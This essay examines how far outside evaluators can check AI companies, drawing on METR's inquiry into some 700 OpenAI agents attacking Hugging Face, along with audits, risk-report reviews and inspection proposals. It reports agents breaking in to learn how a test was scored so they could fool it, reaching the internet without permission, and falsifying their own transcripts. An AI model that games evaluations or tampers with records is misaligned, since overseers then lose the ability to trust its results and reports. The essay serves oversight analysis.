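The investigators checked the transcripts against the tens of thousands of messages that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, a copy of which OpenAI had handed over. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six, then repeated the exercise on a larger sample. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

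OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The selection rule this time was simply to include every test run of the two main models that had used the message board during the attack period. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, a random sample would have done this well only about once in 3,000 attempts.

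OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so this test could not reveal anything missing from both. The investigators also estimated that they had only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts had small gaps. Even so, a sceptical reader can see how they reached these figures and where the figures might be wrong.

The investigators learned only on the last of their extra visits that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though every case they saw was a small and obvious experiment. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the public report would not have mentioned it. If the engineer's manager shows an evaluator twenty clean monitoring logs, the evaluator should likewise ask how many logs there are and who picked those twenty.

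### What they confirmed, added and could not see

METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators also confirmed OpenAI's account that an internal research model did most of the damage. That model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most or all of the rest.

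In July, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring, and that finding particular answers was a lesser reason (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This is arguably worse for anyone who relies on tests to show that a model is safe, because a way of fooling the scorer could spoil every result rather than just one.

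The outsiders also quoted some of the agents' reasoning word for word. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI let it publish only thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others.

OpenAI's report, published on the same day, covers events that the outsiders could not examine, some of them embarrassing. According to OpenAI, in May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI paused such tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began. It says the significance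 of the messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

| Claim | Evidence for it | Did the outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts and messages | Yes |
| The attack ended on 13 July | Transcripts and Hugging Face's own account | Yes |
| The research model was not meant for release | OpenAI's word | No |
| Leaders missed the significance of the messages | OpenAI's word | No, outside the agreed questions |
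| Agents broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July | OpenAI's word | No, outside the agreed dates |

OpenAI gains nothing obvious from admitting that its staff saw early signs, so the admission is fairly credible. The claim that its leaders did not understand what those signs meant is more convenient for the company. Whether OpenAI listened to its employees depends partly on what the people who saw the signs told their managers. Someone may have urged OpenAI to stop the tests in June, or everyone may have thought the behaviour harmless. Emails and incident tickets would probably show which, but the investigators had no authority to ask for them.

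METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and Greenblatt stresses that their task did not include confirming its claims. Readers who saw the two reports appear together might easily assume that METR and Redwood had approved both.

### Who had the last word

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. In return, METR could state whether the cuts mattered. It wrote at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than OpenAI, about whether the cuts mattered.

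METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

METR admits in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

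An evaluator under this pressure would be more likely to understate a company's faults than to exaggerate them, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its reassurances. In the earlier example, the chance of danger after a warning was 16 per cent, and an inspection that found nothing lowered it to 2 per cent. If the inspectors kept quiet about half the problems they found, a clean report would lower it only to about 10 per cent. Any problem they did publish would be as informative as before.

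Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong were blunter. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and future access depended on the company's goodwill. The reader praised the investigators' work but wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The complaint is more convincing about the questions nobody could ask than about the answers, because METR published its methods and a long list of their weaknesses.

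One of those weaknesses is serious. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the agents made mistakes and sometimes described misconduct too charitably, and it could not rule out that they had misled it. The officials who investigated Madoff also relied on information from the suspect, though METR at least knew it was doing so and told its readers. The count of agents is probably reliable enough, but METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is more doubtful, because a charitable reader of transcripts would be most likely to miss such attempts.

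### When the evaluator disagrees

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning that they might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October, which drew on drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic released this review and an internal one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations.

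Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. METR had read an unredacted version dated 11 February and then a revised one dated 3 March, which the review covers. Unlike the public, a reviewer who sees the full text can judge whether the redacted passages support or undermine the argument. METR thought the evidence was generally clearly presented but saw places where more analysis would help.

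METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published a second review that took them into account and explained in an appendix how it differed from the first. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

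METR's criticism makes its agreement with other reports more informative, because an evaluator who approved everything would tell the public no more than a motivated insider who warns about every training run. The criticism doesn't mean that the danger was high, since a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is poor.

These reviews are narrower than the Hugging Face inquiry in one respect. METR judged an argument Anthropic had written, using mostly evidence Anthropic supplied, and was not searching the company's records for problems nobody had mentioned. If the people who wrote the report never heard about the engineer's two days without monitoring, the reviewers would learn of them only by asking the right question. An insider who could speak to the reviewers could tell them what to ask.

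Somebody also has to request a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators ongoing access, which extends an approach METR had already tried. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher found weaknesses in the software, and METR published that finding.

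An evaluator who had been at OpenAI since the spring might have noticed the agents' messages in May. Nobody would have had to negotiate access after the attack, and OpenAI could not have excluded the earlier events by choosing the dates under review. The engineer could also tell a resident evaluator which log to open, without copying a document or taking one out of the building. She would still need to know that her confidentiality agreement allowed the conversation.

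By the end of November some access had apparently begun, though less than the companies had promised, as thezvi complained. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company can end it. For a suspected insider, much depends on whether staff can approach the evaluator without telling a manager, and whether the evaluator can follow up what they say without asking the company's permission.

### Audits under law and by agreement

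A legal duty could make it harder for a company to refuse a check, but how much this would help an employee depends on the details. California legislators have considered two approaches. Under one, the 2025 version of the bill SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage.

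Developers would have volunteered for certification, chosen which organisation to approach, and presumably paid for its work. An organisation could have attracted customers by being lenient, although one that was too lenient might have lost the state's approval. The process would have started with a developer's application, not an employee's complaint.

Another California bill, AB 1405, dealt with auditors. Its 2025 text would have made people who carry out legally required audits of AI systems enrol with the state, and would have given the public a way to report their misconduct. An employee who saw an auditor ignore evidence could have used that channel. But the bill did not itself require any AI company to be audited.

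The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company chose its own auditor, paid it and defined the questions, the auditor would face the same pressures as METR, plus the pressure of depending on the company for its fee. Insiders would be better served if someone else chose the auditor and paid it from a fund supported by all the companies, and if a specific warning from an employee could start an inspection.

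### Too few evaluators

METR carried out nearly all of the checks described here. It also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Two reviews by the same small group are not fully independent of each other, and the group could lose much of its work if it quarrelled with one large company.

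METR wants companies to record misbehaviour by AI agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. It had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face inquiry took three people about four weeks from agreement to publication. If all three worked on it full time, thirty such inquiries would take about 1,800 working days, or a year's work for eight people. Most incidents would need much less. AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay for that, but they often want to hire the people who can do this work.

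More evaluators could test some of the premises behind forecasts of catastrophe, though they would not settle the forecasts themselves. METR wanted to know whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, a question its agreement did not cover. Experiments on the model could have partly answered it, but OpenAI had locked the main model away after the attack and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been prudent, but it left an important premise of many warnings untested.

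### Inspections combined with staff interviews

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would give inspectors access to staff as well as machines. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how rival states could check each other's compliance. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

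The technical layers could eventually be very accurate, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers solve many problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

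A violation is more likely to come out in protected interviews when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, whatever the others do. If three people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is 27 per cent. If twenty know, it is 88 per cent. But if all twenty follow one manager's lead out of loyalty, the chance may be little better than with one person.

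Interviews would also make it safer for a suspected insider to speak. If an inspector talks privately to everyone on her team, her manager can't infer from her interview that she complained. He also can't infer a complaint from a regulator's visit if the regulator sometimes visits without having received one. If she says monitoring was off in March and a colleague says it was never off, the inspector can ask for the log.

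Interviews help inspectors find the record, which they can then use to check what people said. Baker and colleagues also want inspectors to keep sensitive information secret, and they warn that a state or company could abuse improved lie detectors. They suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear arms control. A company would then gain much less by withholding the log.

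Even a perfect inspection would only show whether a company had followed the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to work out whether the rule prevents the intended harm. If the log proves that monitoring was on throughout the run, the engineer was wrong about March, but she may still be right that the monitoring would have missed the behaviour that frightened her.
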